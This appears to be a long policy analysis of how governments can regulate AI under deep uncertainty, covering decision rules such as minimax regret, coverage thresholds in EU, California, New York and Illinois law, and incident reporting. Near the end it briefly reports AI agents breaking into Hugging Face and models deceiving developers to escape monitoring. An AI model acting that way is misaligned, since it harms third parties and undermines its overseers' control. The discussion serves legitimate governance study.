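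False alarms matter much less in this calculation. Even if the government raised one every time the route stayed closed, capacity first would cost 16.4. But the calculation probably understates the harm of false alarms. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that they erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, which would make the government slower to act on the next alarm.

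All of this assumes that someone can supply *p*. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) defends using probabilities even where nobody can measure them. Savage shows that anyone who can rank all the available options, ignoring any circumstances in which the options turn out the same, is in effect assigning a probability to every event. These probabilities are *personal*, and two reasonable people can hold different ones. Savage's argument gives each minister a reason to be consistent, but it doesn't give a cabinet a way to decide whose number to use.

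### Minimax regret

Savage also describes a rule, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, that needs no probability for the disputed event. For each state of the world, the analyst finds the best option and calculates how much worse every other option does. This shortfall is the option's *regret* in that state. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the analyst chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

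In the example, the dispute is over whether the route opens. If it does, adopting the rule now loses 60 on average, doing nothing loses 100 and capacity first loses 38, so their regrets are 22, 62 and 0. If the route stays closed, they lose 10, 0 and 2, which are also their regrets because the best loss is zero. Capacity first therefore has the smallest maximum regret, at 2. If *d* falls to 0.1, capacity first loses 92 when the route opens, 32 more than adopting the rule now.

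| Option | Expected loss, *d* = 0.7 | Largest regret, *d* = 0.7 | Expected loss, *d* = 0.1 | Largest regret, *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now | 20 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 62 | 20 | 40 |
| Capacity first | 9.2 | 2 | 20 | 32 |

At *d* = 0.1, expected loss does not distinguish between the options. Minimax regret clearly favors adopting the rule now, because that criterion gives no weight to the 80% chance that the route never opens.

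Savage uses an example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann to explain why the rule should use regret instead of the plain worst case. Someone watches a coin land many times, then has to state the chance of heads on the next toss, with a penalty that grows with the error. A person who wants only to limit the worst penalty will answer one half, whatever the coin has done so far, because a fair coin is the hardest to predict. Regret leaves out the part of the penalty that nobody could have avoided, so the past tosses affect the answer.

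Even so, Savage considers minimax regret a rule of thumb at best, and in a preface written in 1971 he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. One flaw is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose, with *d* = 0.1, that someone proposes a subsidy for AI companies that would gain 25 if the route stays closed and lose 200 if it opens. The subsidy has a maximum regret of 140, so the government rejects it. But the missed gain of 25 now counts against every other option when the route stays closed. The maximum regret of the rule, the government's original choice, rises to 35, while capacity first stays at 32. The government therefore switches to capacity first because of a proposal it rejected. Savage compares this to a customer who orders duck instead of chicken on hearing that the butcher also has geese. The switch seems less strange in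 a committee, where a new proposal can shift the compromise.

The answer also depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. The figures above average over whether the rule fits and whether the government spots the danger. An analyst who treats each combination as a separate state gets maximum regrets of 99 for the rule, 91 for capacity first and 90 for doing nothing, so doing nothing is narrowly the best choice by this measure. Minimax regret is a useful check on a decision, but a government should not rely on it alone.

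### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out a method for what they call *deep uncertainty*, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results. All three conditions hold for AGI. Their method, *robust decision making*, is to look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

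1. Analysts and interested parties list the policies available, the factors outside the government's control, the different standards by which people would judge the outcome, and the ways in which all these might affect one another.
2. A computer combines them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one policy with one possible future.
3. The computer works out each policy's regret in each future, by each standard, and the analysts pick a policy whose regret is small almost everywhere.
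4. The computer searches for futures in which that policy fails.
5. The analysts repair the policy or propose a new one, and repeat the search.
6. When few failures remain, the parties ask how likely those would have to be to change the choice.

People need a computer for this because they are poor at following long chains of cause and effect. Lempert and colleagues cite research in which people's mental simulations usually contained no more than three variables and six steps.

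In the worked example, with *d* at 0.7, passing the rule now costs 10 + 50*p*, doing nothing costs 100*p*, and building capacity first costs 2 + 36*p*. Capacity first is therefore cheapest whenever *p* is above about 3%, so an expert who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 90% can support the same policy without settling their dispute. This result depends on *d*. At *d* = 0.1, capacity first is never the single best choice, because doing nothing is cheaper if *p* is below 20% and the rule is cheaper if it is above. The obvious remedy is to spend more on noticing danger and on passing rules quickly. When *p* is 0.2, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.7 saves 10.8, which is more than the strict rule's fixed cost of 10.

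Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. None of the fixed strategies they tested was robust. They then tried strategies that aimed at a milestone, but the computer found futures in which the most promising of these did badly. They finally chose a "safety valve", which Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, describe for climate change as a way to make sure that emissions fall without the cost climbing too high. The team also described the safety valve's worst case so that decisionmakers would know what risk they were accepting.

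The method can only test futures that its users think to include. Lempert and colleagues regard too narrow a range as its greatest weakness and would rather include some implausible futures than leave out one that matters. An AI ministry that examined only different speeds of scaling would not learn how its plan performs if AGI arrives by Byrnes's route. The ministry would also lack a trusted simulation to run because, according to RAND, no one has systematically tried to reproduce the leading models of AI progress. For now, a government might learn more from many simple models with openly stated assumptions than from one elaborate model.

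### Plans that change with the evidence

Robust policies are often adaptive, meaning that they start with one set of actions and specify how these will change as information arrives. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies a formal version of this problem, in which a person can at each stage either stop and take a definite action or pay to collect more information, and a wrong action causes a loss. Capacity first is a simplified case in which the government pays once and gets one chance to see the danger.

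In James Dewar's *assumption-based planning*, which the US Army has used, planners list the assumptions whose failure could bring the plan down. They then choose *shaping actions* to make a good future more likely, *hedging actions* to limit the damage if an assumption fails, and *signposts*, observations that would show a need to change course. For AI, a government's shaping action might be to fund safety research that applies to several routes to AGI, and its hedging action might be to rehearse an emergency response. A signpost might be a small laboratory using very little compute to match a frontier model's performance.

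Adaptive plans work best when they also close off some choices. Lempert and colleagues give the example of a construction project that must first pass an environmental assessment. Opponents and supporters can both accept this requirement if they believe the result will settle whether building goes ahead. If either side expects the government to ignore the assessment, the agreement serves no purpose.

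Lempert and colleagues also warn that decisionmakers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, hoping the problem will go away or pass to someone else. Readers can usually tell from the plan, because a serious one specifies what observation would trigger action, what the action is and who must take it. Winter and Bullock's radical optionality does not yet meet this standard because it includes no test for when to start regulating.

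### What the example leaves out

In the example, the rule costs 10 however long the government waits, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests that the cost will rise. If waiting has no other effect, capacity first stays ahead until a later rule costs about 59, nearly six times as much. But companies that have become entrenched may also be able to block the rule altogether. That would lower *d*, the change to which capacity first is most vulnerable.

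The assumption that a rule written later always fits is also generous. If it fitted only half the time, capacity first would cost 16.2, still below 20 but by a much smaller margin. The example also ignores what a government learns by regulating. A light rule that requires companies to report could itself raise *d*, so acting now and building capacity are less distinct than the three options imply.

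The example involves a single government, whereas several countries and companies would share the danger. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared catastrophe. When the players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. The example also leaves out the possibility that a government abuses its new capacity.

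### Which policies depend on timing

RAND applies similar reasoning to the date of AGI. A common argument is that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s has only acquired its experts and monitoring early. RAND also gives objections to this argument. Compliance costs favor large companies over start-ups, and strict rules can obstruct open-source developers and defensive uses of AI. The argument would also justify almost any spending on precaution if taken to extremes.

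The asymmetry is real for some policies and not for others. In the worked example, a government that prepares for a route that never opens wastes 1 on capacity, or 10 on a strict rule. RAND accordingly sorts policies by how much they depend on the date:

| Policy | Does it depend on when AGI arrives? | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | No | Now |
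| Research, infrastructure and training of talent | No | Continuously, since stopping and restarting is costly |
| Security measures against dangerous abilities | Somewhat; assume an early date | When a system shows the ability, before its release |
| Aggressive safety requirements in the near term | Yes, they assume an early date | Only while the evidence supports that date |
| Waiting to see what happens to jobs | Yes, it assumes a late date | Respond to observed effects, but build the support systems first |

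A government can wait for layoffs before it pays for retraining, but it has to set up the program well before then, because legislation and administration take years. Security measures also need early preparation, since officials can respond to a dangerous ability before release only if they already have access to the system and know how to test it.

RAND expects the policies in the top row to remain useful even if AGI comes from a fundamentally different approach. That is true of experts who can design new tests, but many of the tests themselves suit only today's kind of model. RAND also acknowledges that many of these preparations would not be ready on the shortest credible timelines. A government that takes those timelines seriously should start with what it can finish in months, such as hiring a few people who already understand frontier systems.

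### Resilience, and harms that allow no recovery

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that policy should not rest on probabilities of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policy are just as uncertain. Limiting who can build powerful AI might contain a dangerous system, or it might leave everyone relying on a few models with the same weaknesses.

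They add a political objection that the calculations in this section leave out. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licensing law that makes sense only to those who expect superintelligence would fail this test, while public funding for defenses against AI risks would pass it more easily.

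Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience* instead, which means preparing before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They describe three groups of measures as "no regret" policies that help whatever AI becomes:

- protecting institutions such as the free press;
- building technical and governing capacity, for instance through transparency rules and more expertise in government;
- practical defenses such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

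The two computer scientists expect AI to transform the economy over decades, but much of their list matches what RAND and the supporters of radical optionality recommend. People who otherwise disagree could begin with these measures.

Resilience depends on a society surviving the shock and learning from it. After a financial crash or a computer worm, people repair the damage and change the rules. Nobody could do so after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Mengesha, who also wants more investment in resilience, accepts that prevention still dominates any expected-value calculation about existential risk. Mengesha adds that greater harms and shorter response times make learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible", although nuclear safety and other fields developed their ability to respond that way.

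A fourth option in the worked example is for the government to impose the rule now and also build the capacity to replace it if it doesn't fit. With the original numbers, doing both costs 15.5, compared with 9.2 for capacity first. But the dangerous route then gets through only if the rule fails and the government also misses the danger. If the two failures are independent, the chance of this is 15%, compared with 30% under capacity first. Doing both therefore has the lower cost once the harm exceeds about 310. At a harm of 1,000, it costs 42.5 and capacity first costs 63.2.

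Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that anyone can justify any restriction by choosing a large enough harm. This is a fair warning, but the decision depends on the probability even if no one estimates it. At a harm of 1,000, doing both is the better choice if *p* is above about 6.5%, and capacity alone is better if *p* is between about 0.3% and 6.5%. A government that relies on resilience alone is therefore acting as if the chance of an unrecoverable disaster were low, and it should at least be able to explain why it believes that.

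The problem is most serious for the essay's fourth group of measures, which includes promoting competition and releasing models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government can tighten competition policy later, but it cannot recall every copy of a model once anyone can download the weights.

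## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A *coverage trigger* is the test that decides which developers or models a rule applies to. Most duties in AI laws would make sense on any route to AGI, since a company can report accidents and guard its secrets whatever kind of system it builds. Triggers are more likely to fail if AI develops along an unexpected route, because lawmakers have to pick something they can observe before any harm occurs, and they tend to pick a feature of the systems they already know. Mistakes are also hard to notice, because a company outside the trigger doesn't have to send the government reports that might reveal the gap.

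Legal definitions, like numerical thresholds, can rest on an assumption about the route to AGI. California's SB 53 applies only to a "foundation model", which AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A system that learns by trial and error in simulation, as AlphaZero did, arguably has no data set, so the law might not cover it however much computation it used. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A world model that predicts abstract descriptions and steers a robot would not meet the second condition.

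### The tests in force

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under the version of July 27, 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, providers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting this threshold, but they can argue that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

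Formally, the EU already has a capability-based definition that moves with the frontier, and the compute threshold is a proxy for it. In practice, the threshold has received most of the attention. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and gave the criteria for systemic risk a low priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and Bertuzzi (2026) called it outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The amendments that took effect in July left the threshold at 10²⁵. A week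 later, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The American state laws have two tiers. In California, anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" with basic duties. The duties are heavier if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by their spending on compute, but in 2026 the legislature replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, so a New York professor who discovered Byrnes's brain-like method would have no duties under it. Illinois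 adopted the same compute and revenue tests in July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or designation by the Commission | None | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
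| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Signed July 2026; safety frameworks and audits due from 2028 |

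### Training compute

Helen Toner and Timothy Fist ran workshops on defining frontier AI in 2023. They concluded that compute is useful in a definition but unlikely to be enough alone. Within a given type of model, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small companies. But a new route to AGI could bring a new type of model, for which the same amount of compute might produce a different level of ability.

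Developers know their training compute in advance because they have to reserve the chips. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include two ways to calculate it. The hardware approach multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The architecture approach counts the operations the model's design requires, which for a standard language model is about six per parameter for each word fragment of training text.

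The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to estimate its training compute in two ways. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips could have performed 10²⁵ operations in that time, so the two estimates agree if the chips ran at a third of that speed. An official who assumed full speed would have placed V3 right at the EU threshold. When a developer keeps such figures secret, the government has to rely on what the developer says, on an audit or on the company that rented out the chips.

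It is also becoming less clear which computation should count toward a threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several questions for lawmakers, including whether to count the computation that produced synthetic training data or a training run that failed and was restarted. They also ask whether all use of a model counts as training if it keeps learning while customers use it, and whether the law covers a new model built on a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, while a recital of the EU Act includes it. Developers have a reason to choose whichever answer keeps them under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to US bank customers who split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

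A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. The compute behind frontier models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so regulators would have to raise the threshold at about that rate to keep covering only the leading few models. But algorithms also become more efficient, so to keep covering the same level of ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold by about two-thirds a year, on the estimate in *From AGI to ASI*. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, far below every threshold in the table. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between covering the leading models and covering a fixed level of ability. Toner and Fist prefer to cover the leading models, mainly because they want governments to see what the newest systems can do.

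### How many models will exceed the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 developers will have released 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148).

They assume that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This averages the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data with another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold, giving the forecast three times as much weight. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers did between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The share used by the largest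 single run has varied a lot, so they repeat the calculation 1,000 times, drawing this share at random each time from a range of roughly 5% to 50%.

The historical data come from a database of notable models, which leaves out many lesser ones, and this would push the count down. Including models that never reach the European market would push it up, since the EU Act doesn't cover them. The paper acknowledges that the weighting of the two growth rates is a matter of judgment.

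The forecast has had few real tests. Its figure of 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 is close to the 24 counted by the research group Epoch AI, but Kumar and Manning had already set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. Their intervals also contain every count from 2020 to 2023, but this is weak support because they fitted the method to data from those years. In April 2025 there were about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶, which is compatible with the forecasts of 45 and 7 for the end of that year. For the end of 2026 they predict 24 models above 10²⁶, with an interval from 12 to 38. In July 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring put the number at "only a handful", which would suggest the forecast is too high, but the firm gives no source.

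Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with intervals from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that. But the threshold would rise as developers trained larger models, so it could exclude a model that can still help someone make a weapon.

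### Computation at the time of use

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the most direct challenge to training thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He draws on research suggesting that a tenfold increase in the computation used to answer a question (*inference*) often improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 4 × 0.7), or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is six times California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although the model's actual training computation would be only a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

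Someone with a dangerous purpose may need the boost from extra inference for only a few tasks, which makes it affordable. Ord says the main limit is that many methods of using extra inference reach a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't help. Developers were already raising these plateaus in December 2024, when OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

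Counting inference toward the threshold would be an imperfect solution, because whether the law covered a model would then depend on how someone used it that day. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. He concedes that this would make the law more complicated and its boundary less clear.

The essay assumed that pretraining might have stalled near the size of GPT-4, and that extra computation would mostly go to answering customers' questions. Since then, developers have also put a great deal of computation into reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts toward its threshold, so frontier companies will probably stay above it. Ord's argument matters more for smaller companies that start with a modest model, and for groups of agents. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, hundreds of small models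 working in parallel could be as dangerous as one large model, but a threshold applied to each model separately would cover none of them.

### Training cost

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. Legislators added the cost test because falling chip prices would otherwise have brought a growing number of ordinary models under the bill. An auditor can check costs against invoices, but a company that owns its data centers has no invoice for the compute and must use a market price instead.

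DeepSeek reported that training V3, which was competitive with leading American models, cost $5.576 million, about one-eighteenth of SB 1047's limit. That figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips, so the full cost of being able to build V3 was much higher. But SB 1047 counted only the compute used to train the model, so most of the omitted costs would not have counted toward its limit. A test based on a company's total research spending would have included them.

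At DeepSeek's price, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million, so a model that passed the bill's compute threshold would also pass its $100 million cost threshold. If the price of computation fell by more than about 40%, the cost threshold would become the harder one to meet. As chips become more efficient, it takes more computation to reach a fixed cost threshold, which helps keep a law focused on the largest projects but does not help it cover new methods that cost little.

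New York's original RAISE Act partly addressed cheap models. It set a much lower threshold of $5 million for smaller models that developers train from a larger one to reach similar capabilities, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The 2026 text drops this test.

### Tested capability

A capability trigger applies when a system shows that it can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. This kind of trigger comes closest to what lawmakers want to control, and in principle it works whichever route AI development takes. In practice, only the developer, or testers with access to the system, can find out whether the trigger applies, and usually only after training.

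SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to give yearly advice on the law's definitions, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test based on compute does well on the first two criteria and tolerably on the third, while one based on capability does badly on all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a law applies only to developers who find a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look for one, at a time when the public depends on their research to learn about the risks.

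A government can avoid this last problem by using a cheaper screen to decide which developers must have their models tested, then using the test results to decide which developers have heavier duties. The choice of tests would still favor familiar routes to AGI, since tests written for chatbots reveal little about a system that controls a robot or one that keeps learning after it passes. Even for language models, the result depends on how much computation the testers let the model use when answering.

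The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes gradually moving from a compute-based definition of who is covered to one based on capability. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's 2026 blueprint for a federal law, covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a "workable" capability-based definition, with technical help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The blueprint also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because an AI system that automates research might never be sold.

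ARI deliberately covers only a handful of rich companies, where it thinks the most pressing risks are. That is reasonable while the current approach leads. But a developer must meet both tests to be covered, so one using a cheap new method isn't covered if it fails either. The blueprint gives the regulator a direction for fixing this but doesn't supply the definition, and nobody has yet shown that such a definition will work across several kinds of learning system.

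### Company size and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should cover large AI developers as companies rather than particular models. They compare drugs with banking. A change inside a drug company doesn't make the pills it has already shipped more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking. An AI company might let a rival state steal a secret algorithm, hire a saboteur, or use an unreliable model to monitor its own security. None of these dangers is a property of the model it sells. A company-wide rule also avoids disputes over when an updated model counts as new.

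The sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Tax authorities and auditors already know how to check such figures, although plans are harder to verify than past spending. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one. The United States has only five to ten frontier firms, so such an attempt would be easy to spot.

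This trigger works well when the route to AGI changes inside a covered company. If a frontier developer's automated researchers discovered a method that needed a thousandth of the computation, the new model would fall below a compute threshold, but the company would still be covered. Scott Alexander expects the next approach to come from the existing frontier developers in roughly this way.

The trigger works poorly if the new method comes from somewhere else, as Byrnes expects. Ineffable Intelligence would have to spend nearly all of its $1.1 billion within one calendar year to qualify. California's revenue test is even less suited to start-ups, since a company with no product has no revenue. Ineffable could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and still be subject only to California's basic duties, and even those would apply only if its system counted as a foundation model. World Labs would meet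 the revenue test once AMD owned it, even if its technology stayed the same.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate part of this objection. They accept that dangerous abilities might spread to many companies behind the frontier, but reply that the leading firms would still need special oversight. For the rest, they admit to having no very good answer beyond strengthening society's defenses. This reply depends on small firms lagging behind, so it doesn't help with one that is ahead because it found a better method. California's legislature recognized a similar gap in SB 53, finding that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

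The sample wording also favors the current approach. It covers research on AI models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", trained on large and diverse data sets. To keep the clause applicable if the route to AGI changes, a drafter could delete the references to architecture and training data and keep the aim of building a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the human level.

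### Designation by a regulator

A regulator with the power to designate models can cover a system that numerical tests would miss. The EU's power is the clearest example in force. It can cover a model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the model is general-purpose, so the Commission's emphasis on language, images and video could narrow the power's scope.

The US federal government relies on discretion even more. According to Crowell & Moring, a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. ARI complains that the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. Officials can adapt such a power to whatever route AI development takes, but developers can't predict how it will be used, and an official could use it to favor one company or punish another.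 Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce both problems.

The regulator must also know that a system exists before designating it. Developers below every threshold have no duty to notify the regulator, so this power depends on the government's monitoring.

### Four invented developers

Suppose four developers each have a system that could, at its best, break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The government is considering three triggers: training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, research spending above $1 billion a year, and success at such a break-in during an official test.

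| Developer | Training compute | Yearly research spending | Covered by compute? | Covered by spending? | Covered by tested capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scaler | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab that relies on inference | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then 1,000 times the usual inference | $400 million | No | No | Only if testers pay for the extra inference |
| Start-up with a low-compute learner | 10²² FLOP | $150 million | No | No | Not if it learns the skill after the test |
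| Group adapting open weights | 5 × 10²³ FLOP, added to a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ | $2 million | No | No | Yes, if anyone tests it |

Compute and spending tests both miss the same three developers because both measure size, so a rule covering anyone who meets either test would still miss them. By Ord's rule of thumb, the inference lab's system performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, yet the lab is below even the EU's threshold. Even with $600 million in revenue, it would have no obligations in California, where the revenue test applies only to companies that have met the compute test.

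Ord's additional threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the inference lab. No usable compute threshold would cover the start-up, since one chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish its training run in under four months. Lowering the spending threshold to $100 million would cover both, along with many harmless companies. That is acceptable if companies at first only have to register and allow testing, and heavier duties apply only to those whose systems do badly in the tests or that the regulator designates. Toner and Fist discuss a similar choice between a narrow definition that a regulator can extend and a broad one from which companies can earn exemptions. The broad definition is safer when the route to AGI is uncertain, provided the initial duties stay light.

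The group adapting open weights needs a different solution. SB 53 counts only the computation that the developer itself used, so the original model's training does not add to the group's total. In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times what the group used. Out-Law reported that when the AI Office drafted this rule in 2025, it assumed that no existing modification reached the systemic-risk threshold. A government could instead require the original developer to test, before releasing the weights, what the model can do after someone has retrained it and removed its safeguards.

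Even the lower spending threshold covers the start-up only because it has $150 million to spend. If Byrnes is right that a few researchers with a gaming chip could build such a learner, they would fall below any threshold a legislature could reasonably set, and the government would learn of their work only if somebody reported it.

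## Monitoring for danger and for a change of route

A government has to monitor known developers' systems for dangerous abilities, which requires deep access to a handful of companies. It also has to notice when progress moves to a different method or kind of developer. That requires basic information about thousands of research groups, most of which will never matter to AGI development.

Tools for watching known developers can miss a change of method even when it happens in the open. Between January and October 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl link such gains to reinforcement learning in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, and note that they came largely without larger training runs. An agency that tracked only the size of training runs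 would have noticed little. This change took place at famous companies whose products anyone could test, and outsiders would have much less evidence of a similar change at a start-up with no product.

### What companies have to report

California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice has similar requirements, as Winter and Bullock note. The regimes differ mostly in what the government learns privately and when.

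Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on how it trained the model and how the model differs from its earlier ones. Of all these disclosures, the report to the AI Office is the most likely to reveal a new method, but only when the model is about to be released.

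The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have given more notice. Every quarter, companies would have reported any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that they planned for the next six months, and any very large computing cluster. They would then have answered questions about who owned the model weights, how they protected them and what their safety tests had found. But the proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. Such a rule would give officials notice of a new method before training began, whatever the developer's revenue, but only if the method needed a lot of compute.

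Public reports let outsiders compare companies and catch mistakes, but companies leave out whatever might help a rival or an attacker. Confidential reports can include that material, although citizens then can't tell whether anyone acted on it. SB 53 partly combines the two. A company may redact what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

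California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count. Many near misses therefore don't have to be reported. California's attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If an agency had received reports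 of even half of these incidents as they happened, it could have looked for a pattern long before the state sued.

### Employees who come forward

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team has to rely on general employment law, and a contractor may have even less protection. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

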